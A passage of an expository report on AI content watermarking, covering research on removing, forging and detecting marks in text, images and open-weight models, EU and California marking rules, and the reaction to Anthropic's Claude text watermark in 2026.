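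The attacker also doesn't have to preserve the meaning. A student who wants a good grade will accept a different essay that earns the same grade. The theorem doesn't help an attacker who can accept only a few wordings, such as someone who needs to keep an exact quotation.

The theorem does not establish how hard it is to remove a watermark. The attacker needs more changes when the mixing time is longer or when few changes preserve quality. The proof assumes that mixing is reasonably fast, an assumption that has to be tested for each kind of content. Nemecek and colleagues therefore treat the result as a reason to reject the claim that watermarks are inescapable, but not as evidence that they are easy to remove.

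Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues tested both assumptions on marked text in *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025). To measure mixing, they took two answers to the same prompt, altered one of them up to 1,000 times, and asked language models which of the two the result came from. Together, the models identified the right one in all 4,555 tests. The best automatic judge of quality agreed with human ratings only about 77 per cent of the time. The attacks removed the watermark 26 per cent of the time, but only about 10 per cent of the time if people also had to find the text as good as before.

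This is good evidence that the attack used in the proof was resource-intensive in 2025, but it doesn't show that the marks were safe. A text can remain recognisably related to the original long after it has lost the statistical surplus that a detector needs. Zhang and colleagues pushed average scores below the usual detection threshold on all three text watermarks they attacked, with only a small loss of quality as judged by GPT-4. They also expected both assumptions to become easier to meet as models improved, and models have become much better judges of text since either experiment.

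The theorem does not rule out weak watermarks. They can identify text that someone copies and pastes, help developers keep AI output out of their training data, and make cheating or mass-produced misinformation harder. A legal requirement that marks withstand ordinary handling is achievable, but California's phrase "extraordinarily difficult to remove" comes closer to describing a strong watermark.

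### Marks inside downloadable weights

The attackers in these studies start with text from a marked model because they have no unmarked model that is equally strong. Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that an attacker who had one would use it instead. Open weights can give many users such a model, so they would not need to attack the text.

Green lists and tournaments are both applied after the model has calculated its probabilities, in code that anyone running the weights can replace. To have any chance of lasting, the mark has to be in the weights, so that ordinary sampling favours certain tokens. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the basic difference between marking closed and open models.

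Developers have tried several ways of building a mark into a model's weights. One adds the preference for certain tokens as a separate component of the last layer, but many open models have no such component, so a user can easily spot and remove it. *OpenStamp* (2026) instead alters the last layer's existing weights, which turn the model's internal state into token scores. GaussMark adds random noise, generated from a secret key, to some of the model's weights, and *MarkTune* (2025) improves the balance between GaussMark's detectability and the quality of the text. Stable Signature trains the final stage of an image generator to put a fixed code into every picture it produces.

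A more direct approach is to train a second model to imitate a large amount of text written by a marked model. The second model learns the green-list rule only partly. In one test by Xue and colleagues, the chance that a marked text scored higher than an unmarked one fell from 99 per cent with the original rule to 84 per cent with the learned one. When the lists depended on two preceding tokens instead of one, the chance was 54 per cent, barely better than a coin toss. Xue and colleagues instead train the model and the detector together, so that the detector looks for the pattern the model has learned.

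A watermarking rule that depends on several preceding tokens is harder for outsiders to work out, but it is also harder to train into a model. Designers can make the mark easier to detect by strengthening the model's preference for the tokens the rule favors, but this makes the writing worse.

Putting the mark in the weights does not make it permanent, because the user can change any number in the file. Removing it takes more skill and computing time than deleting a few lines of code, though how much more has to be determined by experiment. The developer also has to keep the original, unmarked weights secret.

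### Public detectors, secret keys and forgery

In the basic forms of both text methods, the same key adds and reads the mark. If the provider publishes the key, anyone can check a text, but anyone can also forge the mark by using the favoured tokens or evade detection by avoiding them. If the provider keeps the key secret, the public has to rely on the provider's word. Fábrega and colleagues remark that such a mark is not a "disclosure" in the narrow sense, because most people cannot read it.

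A provider can compromise by keeping the key and answering queries through a website, as the EU and California expect. Each answer still reveals a little about the rule. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that mapping every green list by trial and error would require submitting about V^(1+h) tokens, where V is the vocabulary size and h is the number of preceding tokens that determine the list. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 2.5 billion tokens for h = 1, which is conceivable, and about 3 × 10²³ for h = 4, which is not. But a forger needs only some of this information, and a larger h makes the mark more fragile because changing one word alters the lists for several words after it. Providers can also limit how often one person may submit small variations of the same text, though a public detector has to remain useful to newsrooms that check a lot of material.

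Nemecek and colleagues want detectors to report a score as well as a verdict, so that outsiders can check a provider's claims about its watermark. But an attacker could use the same score to see whether his last change had helped.

Cryptography can ease some of this tension. In a public-key watermark, the provider adds the mark with a secret key, and anyone can read it with a published key that can't be used to make new marks. *PVMark* (2025) keeps the usual secret-key methods, including green lists and SynthID-Text, but is designed to let outsiders verify that the provider ran the detector honestly. Neither approach prevents removal, and a published detection key lets an attacker check as often as he likes whether his changes have removed the mark.

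Outsiders can sometimes find out whether a service uses a green-list watermark without having the key. They ask the model to make the same choice in many contexts and look for a preference that changes with the context. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) cautions that the test works only if the model is uncertain about the choice, and that some natural preferences look exactly like a watermark. Such a test could help a regulator check whether a company marks its output, but it cannot show where a particular text came from.

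Another kind of forgery alters text that the model has already marked, so it doesn't require the key. If a model writes 1,000 tokens, all of them green, and someone changes 200 of them, at least 600 green tokens remain even in the worst case. With γ = 0.5, that gives a z of about 6.3, well above the threshold. Kirchenbauer and colleagues present this robustness as a strength, but it also means that someone could insert false or abusive passages into a harmless AI answer and the detector would still attribute the whole text to the provider. By contrast, altering a file invalidates its C2PA digital signature.

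How a provider assigns its keys also determines whether it can trace people. SynthID-Text, as published, encodes no information about the user. But a provider that gave each customer a different key could trace a text to a customer by trying each key. Nemecek and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company could tell whether customers had separate keys, so how far a promise of anonymity can be trusted depends on how well the keys are audited.

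Using many keys or many detectors also increases false alarms. Suppose the EU succeeds in connecting the detectors of 30 providers, and each wrongly flags 1 per cent of unmarked texts. If the errors are independent, a text written by a person has a 26 per cent chance of being flagged by at least one detector (1 − 0.99³⁰). To reduce that chance, each detector would need a much stricter threshold, and would then miss more marked texts.

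### What partial coverage is worth

Even a good detector can find only the marks that somebody added and nobody removed. The following calculation is illustrative. It takes one million texts and assumes that:

- AI wrote 30 per cent of them;
- 60 per cent of the AI texts come from providers that add marks;
- 70 per cent of those marks survive until someone checks the text;
- the detector has a true-positive rate of 56 per cent, which means that it flags 56 per cent of the texts that still carry a mark;
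- its false-positive rate is 1 per cent, which means that it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the texts without one.

The two detector rates come from Nemecek and colleagues' test of SynthID-Text on 400-token passages, where the weaker of two results was 56 per cent. The other figures are assumptions.

Of the 300,000 AI texts, 180,000 were originally marked and 126,000 still have the mark. The detector finds 70,560 of these. It also flags 8,740 of the 874,000 texts without a mark, including 1,740 AI texts.

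| | AI-made | Human-written | Total | Share that is AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 72,300 | 7,000 | 79,300 | 91% |
| Not flagged | 227,700 | 693,000 | 920,700 | 25% |

Before the check, any given text had a 30 per cent chance of being AI-made. A flag raises that to about 91 per cent, while the absence of a flag lowers it only to about 25 per cent. A flag is much stronger evidence than its absence because AI texts are 24 times as likely as human texts to get one, but most texts of both kinds get none (76 per cent of AI texts and 99 per cent of human texts).

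A better detector would change this only slightly. If it found every surviving mark and made no errors, 20 per cent of the unflagged texts would still be AI-made, because 174,000 AI texts would have no mark to find. If instead every provider added marks and all of them survived, but the detector stayed the same, the figure would be 16 per cent. Finding no mark is reassuring only when nearly all AI texts are marked, nearly all the marks survive and the detector finds nearly all of those.

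The value of a flag depends on how common AI text is. If AI wrote only 3 per cent of the million texts and everything else stayed the same, 43 per cent of the flagged texts would be AI-made. A school that checks thousands of mostly honest essays therefore needs a false-positive rate far below 1 per cent. Even a correct flag shows only that a model was involved, since an essay that a student wrote and then had a chatbot polish can carry the same mark.

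## Laboratory tests of marks in open-weight models and edited content

The usefulness of a flag depends on how many marks survive and how many of those a detector finds. Laboratories can measure both, but the results depend on what the experimenters do to the mark. Some marks are lost by accident, such as when a website recompresses a picture or a developer adapts a model to a new task. Casual removal takes a few minutes and no skill, such as when a student asks another chatbot to reword an essay. Determined removal takes expertise or computing power, though one expert can do it for many people. A mandate could work despite accidental loss and casual removal but still fail against determined removal.

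### How often a detector finds an intact text watermark

Nemecek and colleagues tested SynthID-Text, the tournament-based watermark that Google uses, on two open-weight models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 500 open-ended questions three times: with the watermark, without it from the same random starting point, and without it from a different starting point. Comparing the two unmarked answers showed how much ordinary answers differ by chance. The researchers could not run the same test on Gemini or Claude because outsiders cannot switch those models' watermarks off.

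The team set limits in advance for what counted as a negligible difference, and every result on prose stayed within them. Marking lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts a text, by 0.3 per cent on both models. Changing only the starting point left perplexity unchanged on one model and raised it by 1.5 per cent on the other. A language model compared marked and unmarked answers without being told which were which. It rated most pairs as ties and favoured neither kind by much in the rest. These tests compared single answers, so they could not show that repeated answers to one question become more alike if a provider always uses the same key.

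Each model attempted each of 364 programming problems ten times. Gemma's programs passed their tests 61.4 per cent of the time without the watermark and 61.8 per cent with it. Llama's pass rate fell from 63.8 per cent without the watermark to 60.7 per cent with it, a small drop that is probably not due to chance.

Detection was the bigger weakness. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, the detector found 39 per cent of marked 200-token prose passages for both models. At 400 tokens, it found 59 per cent for Gemma and 56 per cent for Llama. For code, a marked sample scored higher than an unmarked one only 55 to 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

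This detector would miss about six in ten unedited marked passages near 200 tokens long. The EU's Code of Practice calls for a text watermark above that length. Nemecek and colleagues used a simple detector that averages the scores of all tokens, and Google's published software also includes a trained one that may do better. Their figures are for the method in its standard form, and a company's own settings could give different results.

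### Accidental loss in open-weight text models

A lasting mark in an open-weight model has to be in the weights. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) tried two ways of putting it there, using Meta's Llama 2 7B as both teacher and student. The student learned either to match the marked teacher's token probabilities or to imitate its marked texts. They also trained a much smaller model that splits text into tokens differently, using the same teacher.

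People often edit open models and share the results. As evidence, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, cite almost 200,000 models on the hosting platform Hugging Face, with more than 200 million downloads. They marked Llama 2 7B in several ways, altered it as users commonly do, and had each altered model write 100 passages of 200 tokens. The table gives the true-positive rate at a 5 per cent false-positive rate for two of the marks, GaussMark and a green-list watermark that the model learned from a teacher model.

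| Change to the marked model | Learned green-list mark | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Deletion of half the weights | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Equal merger with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| 2,500 steps of training on maths problems | 55% | 66% |
| 2,500 steps of training on general web text | 22% | 29% |

Compression and deletion make a model smaller while preserving as much of its behaviour as possible, including its preference for certain tokens. Merging combines the weights of two models, which dilutes the mark. Fine-tuning, or further training, changes the weights in small steps, so training on unmarked text gradually returns the model to ordinary word choices. A detection rate of 22 per cent is poor, because the detector would flag 5 per cent of texts even if no signal remained. Each test used only 100 passages,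 so the figures near 50 per cent have a margin of error of about ten points.

The maths result also makes the mark look more durable than it was, because the team tested it on news text. The mark had weakened much more in mathematical text. A hospital that adapted a marked model to medical writing might therefore lose the mark mainly in medical text.

More training on marked text helps somewhat. In a test on the older and smaller GPT-2, Gloaguen and colleagues used about 9 billion tokens to teach the mark instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detector found 63 per cent of passages instead of 47 per cent, at a stricter false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The extra training would cost far more on a large model.

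Developers can also train a mark to survive a particular kind of change, such as merging with another model. More than 40,000 merged models are public on Hugging Face, according to *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers repeatedly simulated a merger with the unmarked original while training a mark into Llama 3.1 8B, so that the mark would survive a real one. With one common merging method, detection improved by 25 points on average and by up to 51. The training took about six hours on eight graphics cards, compared with four hours on four cards for an ordinary mark, and a developer who can afford to build such a model can easily afford either.

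Fine-tuning still caused most of the loss in detection. It cut the detection rate from about 98 per cent to 15–25 per cent on the subject of the new training and 28–40 per cent on other subjects. Merging two fine-tuned copies then restored part of the more durable mark, because both copies came from the same marked model. Scharff and colleagues tested only short chains of mergers, on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

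### Newer text marks and an outside test

*OpenStamp* marks a model's text by altering the model's last layer. In its developers' tests this August, the detector found nearly every unedited passage of 200 tokens at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. After another language model had reworded the passages, it still found 91 per cent of those from Llama 2 7B and 79 per cent of those from Mistral-7B. Detection rates for older marks in the weights were between 41 and 72 per cent. This is good evidence that a mark in open weights can survive casual attempts to remove it.

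The developers also fine-tuned the marked Llama model to follow instructions, as people often do with a newly released model. The detector then found the mark in every news passage but in only 70 per cent of answers to instructions. A cruder attempt to remove the mark by replacing the marked layer left the model almost unusable, even after retraining on 800 million tokens.

Three months later, Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026), in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, tested the same method on the same two models. They used passages of only 64 tokens and set the threshold in advance so that false alarms could not exceed 1 per cent. The detector found 94.8 per cent of passages from the unaltered Llama model and 85.4 per cent from Mistral. Compressing the models or deleting 30 per cent of their weights made little difference. After a short run of ordinary fine-tuning,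 detection fell to 28.8 per cent for Llama and 11.6 per cent for Mistral.

The settings of that run imply about two million tokens of training text, a tiny amount for a language model. The altered models predicted the test passages slightly better than before, so there was no sign that losing the mark had reduced quality. The same training can therefore remove a mark whether or not the user intends it to.

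The test was harsher than the developers' own because a detector has less to work with in 64 tokens than in 200. The altered models' passages still usually scored higher than unmarked ones, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them but also caused more false alarms. The threshold that Shekhar and colleagues used produced no false alarms on either model's 500 unmarked passages. The researchers also derived an upper limit on the share of marked texts that the detector could miss, but it was 100 per cent in all eight cases and so gave no guarantee.

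Another new design uses mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many specialised parts. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports that after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, its detector still found 60 per cent of marked texts from one such model and 66 per cent from another. Detection of two older marks fell to between 17 and 39 per cent after the same fine-tuning. Detection of the new mark fell mostly in the first 500 steps, then levelled off.

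That is real progress since 2025, and enough to help an investigator trace a propaganda campaign with hundreds of articles.

### Marks built into image generators

Image generators raise the same problem. In *The Stable Signature* (2023), Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues put their mark in the generator's decoder, the final part that turns a compressed representation into pixels. They had first trained the detector to cope with common changes such as cropping and compression. They also tried to remove the mark from the model, but this badly damaged the pictures, which seemed to show that the mark was robust.

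A year later Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Signature is Unstable*, removed the Stable Signature mark from the open model Stable Diffusion 2.1 while preserving the quality of its pictures. They had to alter the model only once, and every picture it made afterwards was unmarked.

Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues at Meta have since developed a successor called DistSeal, described in *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026). They hide a 64-bit code in the compressed representation, then train either the main generator or the decoder to reproduce it. Bit accuracy is the share of the 64 bits that the detector reads correctly, and guessing gives 50 per cent. With the mark in the decoder, bit accuracy averaged 96.8 per cent over a range of edits. After several edits to the same picture it was 91 per cent, compared with at most 78 per cent for Stable Signature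 on the same model.

The team fine-tuned the main generator on 50 unmarked pictures of one kind of object, as a user might for a personal project. Bit accuracy fell to 70–82 per cent on one model and 65–76 per cent on another, depending on how fast the model learned.

Bit accuracy is the share of a mark's bits that the detector reads correctly, not the share of marked pictures it detects. At 70 per cent, the detector reads about 45 of the 64 bits correctly. If the bits it reads from an unmarked picture are like coin tosses, at least 45 will match by chance in about one picture in 1,300, so 45 matches are still good evidence of a mark. At 65 per cent, it reads about 42 bits correctly. A website that accepted 42 matches as proof would wrongly flag about one in 120 unmarked pictures, or 8,400 in every million. A stricter threshold would miss more of the marked pictures.

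A developer can avoid this kind of fading by putting the mark in the decoder, which most users leave alone when they adapt a model, but the mark then lasts only as long as the user keeps that decoder. Rebuffi and colleagues recommend marking the main generator if an unmarked decoder is already public, as it is for many existing models. They acknowledge that either mark can still be removed.

California's hosting rule applies only to platforms that act knowingly, so it may not apply when a mark fades by accident. A hobbyist could adapt a marked generator, weaken the mark without knowing it and upload the result. The platform would not know either unless it tested the model.

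Adding a second watermark can also weaken the first. A company that builds an app on a marked open model may add its own watermark to meet EU requirements. When Rebuffi and colleagues added a second watermark to pictures from one of their models, the average bit accuracy of the built-in mark fell by seven or eight points. When the same picture was also edited several times, the second watermark lowered the built-in mark's accuracy by more than 20 points. On another model, the average loss was under two points. The team tested research models that generate images of objects from a fixed list of categories, and has not yet extended the method to video.

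### Removing marks from finished content

Ordinary edits do little damage to a good image watermark. Rebuffi and colleagues also tested the type of watermark most companies use, which software adds to the finished pixels. Its bit accuracy averaged 97.8 per cent across edits such as compression, cropping and colour adjustment, compared with 100 per cent on untouched pictures. The result depends on the developers' choice of edits, because they trained the detector on changes they expected users to make.

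Watermarks in text are more fragile. In the research that Nemecek and colleagues review, they mostly survive light editing, weaken substantially when a second model rewords the text, and do not survive translation. The European Commission does not require a mark on text that AI has merely translated, so an AI-written article can lawfully lose its watermark when AI translates it from German to French, even if no one is trying to hide its origin.

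The best-known test of whether watermarks in pictures survive determined attempts to remove them is "Erasing the Invisible", a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. It attracted 298 participants and 2,722 submissions, according to *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), which compares several AI contests. The contest had two tracks, one for entrants with some information about the watermarks and one for entrants with none. *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”* (2025), by the organisers Ding, An and colleagues, reports that the five best teams in each track removed the marks from at least 89 per cent of the pictures on average, while keeping high visual quality. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025), by the team that won both tracks, concludes that even attackers who know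 very little about a watermark can remove it.

The contest measured what motivated specialists could do against the watermarks of 2024, so it gives no estimate of what ordinary users could do.

In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) at Google write that they mainly aim to make attacks by outsiders too expensive to carry out on a large scale. This is a narrower and easier goal than stopping a determined attacker with full access to the system. It suits a company that keeps its generator and detector on its own servers, but not the developer of an open-weight generator.

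Speech watermarks have similar weaknesses. *ScrambleMark* (2026) describes a way to evade modern speech watermarks without using their detectors. All the affected companies acknowledged the report, but this does not show how often the method succeeds against their products.

### Marks placed on genuine content

A forger can put an AI mark on a real photograph. A politician caught on camera could then cite the mark as evidence that the picture was fake.

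*Optimization-Free Universal Watermark Forgery with Regenerative Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a method that copies certain watermarks onto real or synthetic pictures and needs no expertise from the user. It works on watermarks that a generator builds into a picture's composition. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) reports a method that can remove a watermark or forge it on another picture, using a single marked picture and no knowledge of how the watermark works.

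Google makes each SynthID-Image watermark depend on the picture that carries it, so that a mark copied from one picture should fail on another. The single-picture forgery method was designed to work against watermarks of this general kind, on which earlier forgeries often failed. That is a reason to doubt Google's defence, but it does not show that anyone has forged a SynthID-Image watermark.

Forging a watermark does not produce a valid signature. The Code of Practice calls for both, so a watermark without a signature is a reason to suspect forgery, but only a weak one, because genuine AI-generated pictures often lose the metadata that holds their signature. A photographer whose camera signed the original file is much better protected, because she can produce a signed record that contradicts the forged watermark.

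Gloaguen and colleagues consider forgery less of a concern for open-weight text models. Anyone can make such a model write abusive text that carries a genuine mark, so the mark doesn't show that the developer approved of the content. But they warn that forgery undermines watermarks that carry a longer message, because it allows impersonation. If a provider put an account number in its pictures, a forger who could copy the whole mark could make an innocent customer appear responsible for a fraud. Printer tracking dots carried the same risk because they contained the printer's serial number.

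### What a laboratory cannot measure

Attackers in an experiment always try to remove the mark, but most people outside the laboratory will not, and no experiment can predict how many will. If deceivers try more often than honest users, a mark can remain on nearly all pictures and still be missing from many of the deceptive ones. Suppose that AI tools produce a million marked pictures, 10,000 of them meant to deceive. If one honest user in a hundred and half of the deceivers try to remove the mark, and 89 per cent of them succeed, about 13,300 pictures lose it. That is 1.3 per cent of all the pictures but 45 per cent of the deceptive ones. The 89 per cent is the success rate of contest winners, and the other assumptions are invented.

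Laboratory tests also cannot yet show how well deployed detectors perform. As of September, Nemecek and colleagues knew of no provider that had published how it calibrated its text detector or how often the detector was wrong across the whole population of texts. A provider may also switch the watermark off where the next word is too predictable, and outsiders cannot tell whether it does. Google's published text detector can return "uncertain" as well as "watermarked" or "not watermarked". Its error rates therefore depend partly on how often it returns "uncertain", which an experiment with a single threshold does not capture.

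Researchers have also published few error rates for text that a person wrote and a chatbot then polished, although such essays and job applications are common. Most tests use English, while the EU's rule applies across 24 official languages. Nemecek and colleagues cite evaluations in 11 languages which found that both the quality of marked text and the chance of detecting it varied by language. A threshold that is fair to students writing in English may therefore miss more AI text in another language.

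## What happened after the mandates took effect

Laboratory tests cannot predict how companies and customers will respond to marks in products they use every day. Evidence of their responses began to appear around 2 August 2026, when the duties in the EU and California started. Much of it comes from journalists' audits and the companies' own statements.

### Who signed the EU's Code

About 190 organisations had signed the Code of Practice by the end of July, and the European Commission (2026) counted 266 by 18 November. The total is a poor guide to how much AI output carries a mark, because only 103 organisations had signed the section for providers. The other section, with 219 signatories, is for organisations that use generative AI, such as the jeweller Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania and several Greek news sites. Even the provider list includes firms that sell marking or detection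 tools, and Lufthansa and OpenAI each count as one signatory.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the provider section. So did Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Cohere and Aleph Alpha, which publish the weights of at least some of their models. But the November list did not include Moonshot AI, Alibaba, Ant Group, Amazon or Nvidia, which made most of the leading open-weight models of 2026. Stability AI, Midjourney and xAI were also missing.

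Companies that have not signed the Code must still mark their output in the EU, and some do. Adobe, whose staff helped create the C2PA standard for signed metadata, is not on the list of signatories either. Signing commits an open-weight developer to less than it seems to, because the Code only encourages marks in the weights themselves.

The big providers differ most in how they handle watermarking for text. Google has marked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024, and Anthropic began in August. OpenAI signed the same Code, but Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported on 12 August that OpenAI's watermarking focused mainly on images and audio. The EU's grace period allowed this until 2 December for systems already on the market.

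### Claude's watermark

Anthropic brought text watermarks to wide public attention in the second week of August, when it disclosed that every Claude model released since 2 August would mark its text and that users could not switch the mark off. The company applied the watermark worldwide because it had no durable way to limit it to one region. US export controls had a similar effect in the 1990s, when American users got weak encryption because of restrictions aimed at foreigners.

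Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (14 August 2026) describes the method as a version of SynthID-Text, the tournament-based watermark that Google uses for Gemini. Anthropic promised that the watermark would have no practical effect on quality, add no hidden characters and cost nothing extra. It also said that the mark contains no information about the user and that nobody can trace it to a person, organisation or conversation. As evidence on quality, it cited unpublished internal tests and Google's comparison of marked and unmarked answers from Gemini, a different product.

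The company disclosed the mark's limits, including its weak signal in code and factual passages. The mark may be too faint to detect if Claude only corrects an essay's grammar, but a translation by Claude carries it throughout because Claude chose every word.

By early December the watermark had spread to older models. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, a help page the company keeps updating, listed 19 models with text watermarks, including versions available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services. On six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. Claude also attaches signed metadata to the image files it generates, which anyone can check with a free tool.

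Checking text is harder. In August Anthropic said it would soon offer a detector, but more than three months later it had opened one only to eligible organisations, such as regulators, police, newsrooms, researchers and schools, and to some businesses with legal duties of their own. The Code permits this restriction, so ordinary customers cannot check whether an email carries the mark.

### The customers who left

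Some customers cancelled at once. Business Insider found dozens of people on X who blamed the watermark for their decision to cancel, and interviewed four who had left, as reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026). Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy, gave up a subscription that starts at $100 a month. He worried that a mark would remain on his own writing after Claude had only translated it, checked the spelling or corrected the citations, and that this could cause trouble in workplaces and universities with strict AI rules. Vladislav Rajtmajer, a freelance developer in the Czech Republic, also cancelled mainly because of the watermark, according to the excerpt on Slashdot.

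Anthropic had 300,000 business customers in September 2025, so dozens of posts is a small number. The company told Business Insider that it had seen no rise in cancellations, and Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* found no evidence of a material loss of customers. In the older survey, nearly 30 per cent of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it added a watermark and a rival did not. The two results are not directly comparable, because using a service less is different from cancelling it, and Anthropic gave no figures and spoke within days of the announcement. Still, the fear of losing customers now looks like a weaker reason for a provider to avoid marking.

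Villarroya planned to move to Cursor, a programming tool, and xAI's Grok. xAI has not signed the Code, but the EU's marking rule applies to it just as it does to Anthropic. A customer who wants to avoid marks permanently would therefore have to use a provider that breaks the law or run an unmarked model himself.

Two of the main complaints were about the marking of translations and source code, which the European Commission's guidelines exempt. Anthropic marks them anyway, probably because applying one rule to all text as the model generates it is simpler than determining each answer's purpose. A provider that could reliably leave exempt text unmarked would remove some of its users' reasons for leaving.

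Many critics argued that a watermark must make writing worse because it influences word choice. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the Code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters had discussed the 200-token threshold with major providers for that reason (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). The laboratory comparison by Nemecek and colleagues supports her on prose, though only for open-weight models.

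### Removal tools that nobody could test

Developers published removal tools within days. The most popular came from Guillaume Meyer, an entrepreneur in Paris, who built the first version in about five hours. On 13 August it had more than 4,500 stars, which are roughly bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Six days later it had more than 14,000, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Anthropic’s AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it*). American searches for "AI watermark remover" rose 60 per cent in a week.

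Meyer did not guarantee that his tool worked. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) reports that many of the new tools mainly deleted metadata or hidden characters. Some were also advertised as handling marks from OpenAI and Gemini. Such deletions do not affect Claude's text watermark, which consists entirely of word choices. Meyer admitted at the time that his program's rewriting feature did not yet work. He later added rewriting, which can weaken this kind of watermark, but without access to the detector he could not show that it had.

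Nemecek and colleagues recount that in 2025 people found invisible characters in ChatGPT's output. OpenAI said the characters were a by-product of training, but the episode helps explain the idea that AI companies hide characters in text. A user who remembered it could easily believe that a program for deleting such characters would clean Claude's text too.

By restricting its detector, Anthropic denied the makers of removal tools the kind of feedback that the record industry's website gave attackers in 2000. The restriction also left buyers unable to tell a working tool from a useless one, and SC Media warns that people who install unproven software in a hurry create a security risk. The stars show that thousands of developers were curious, but not how many people ran the program or how many marks it removed.

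Meyer said he supports attribution but objects to a method that "treats authorship as a binary thing", because the same mark appears whether Claude wrote a text or only helped with it. His objection is about what the mark means to readers, so better detection would not resolve it and might make the problem worse by flagging more work that Claude only lightly edited.

### Why outsiders cannot settle the argument

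Users feared that the watermark would spoil the text, secretly identify them, be easy to remove, or be impossible to remove. Research on similar watermarks found that the mark usually survives light editing but disappears in a thorough rewrite, which contradicts both of the last two fears. Nemecek and colleagues sorted the fears and Anthropic's assurances by what it would take to check each one.

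Anyone can inspect the text for hidden characters and compare the number of tokens on a bill. People did inspect the text, and their findings were consistent with Anthropic's account.

Outsiders cannot measure the watermark's effect on quality without Anthropic's cooperation, because they would need pairs of answers from the same Claude model with the watermark on and off, and only Anthropic can produce them. Researchers would also need Anthropic's cooperation to measure removal of the watermark, since this requires access to the detector and a score from it. Anthropic says it does not apply the watermark where an exact answer is required, but it has not published how often that happens, so outsiders cannot work out what share of a long technical document carries a usable signal.

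Identity is the hardest question because outsiders cannot tell whether each customer has a separate key. Even publishing all of Claude's marked and unmarked answers would not settle it. An auditor would have to examine how the company creates, assigns and stores its keys. Buyers of colour printers were worse off for twenty years because they did not know the marks existed.

Nemecek and colleagues propose five remedies:

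1. Providers release matched answers with and without the watermark, along with a detector that reports its score and the threshold for a positive result.
2. Providers disclose which version of the method they use, how strong it is, whether they switch it off for predictable text, and how much of each kind of output that affects.
3. Accredited auditors inspect the keys. Providers also publish their detectors' error rates, and people can dispute a result without depending on the provider alone.
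4. Everyone tests watermarks under one protocol and reports the results separately by language and type of content.
5. Providers agree on a common way to submit a text to each company's detector, and on what to do when a watermark and signed metadata disagree.

A single company could carry out the first two with little effort. Its engineers can produce matched answers by changing one setting, and existing detectors already calculate a score before reducing it to a verdict. Nemecek and colleagues argue that publishing the settings would not help people remove the mark, because successful attacks don't use them. A public score would help attackers, so it would be safer to give scores only to accredited testers at first.

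The other three need institutions that do not exist yet, though the EU has started on one of them. The Code requires signatories to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. If the Commission finds the Code inadequate, it can also impose binding common rules on marking and detection, which could include a shared test.

Nemecek and colleagues blame the August revolt on the lack of verification, arguing that people who cannot check an assurance will assume the worst. This plausibly explains the fears about surveillance and quality, but it explains less about customers such as Villarroya, who complained that the mark stays on work Claude had only translated or polished. Anthropic had already confirmed that this can happen, so these customers would have learned nothing new from an audit.

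### Missing and faulty detectors

Both laws require providers to offer a way to read their marks. On 12 August, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS reported on 13 large providers after 243 tests. The providers included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the image generator Midjourney and the music generator Suno. Seven did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every image from its own generator.

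Indicator described the missing tools as an apparent breach of the law. For older systems, this applied only to California's law at the time, because the EU's grace period ran until December. California's SB 1000 then allowed providers to direct users to someone else's detector, so a company without its own may now comply by linking to a general C2PA reader that can read its marks. The faulty detectors are more worrying, because a newsroom that gets a negative result from a company's own tool may take it as proof that the company's generator did not make the picture.

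The test was early and covered prominent companies that already had reason to prepare. It was also strict, since a detector that missed one image failed, just like one that missed nearly all of them. Gonzalez, writing for Compliance Week, advised companies to treat California's rules as a minimum, because Washington State plans similar requirements from January and he expects Oregon and New York to follow.

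### Labels that disappear on social media

Most people will never use a detector, so they will learn that a picture is synthetic only if the site showing it reads the mark and displays a label. Indicator has twice tested whether sites do this, both times before any of the new duties applied.

In its first audit, published on 23 October 2025, Indicator uploaded 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos to five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 per cent. Pinterest did best, labelling 55 per cent. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool.

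For the second audit, published on 18 March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The results varied widely:

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
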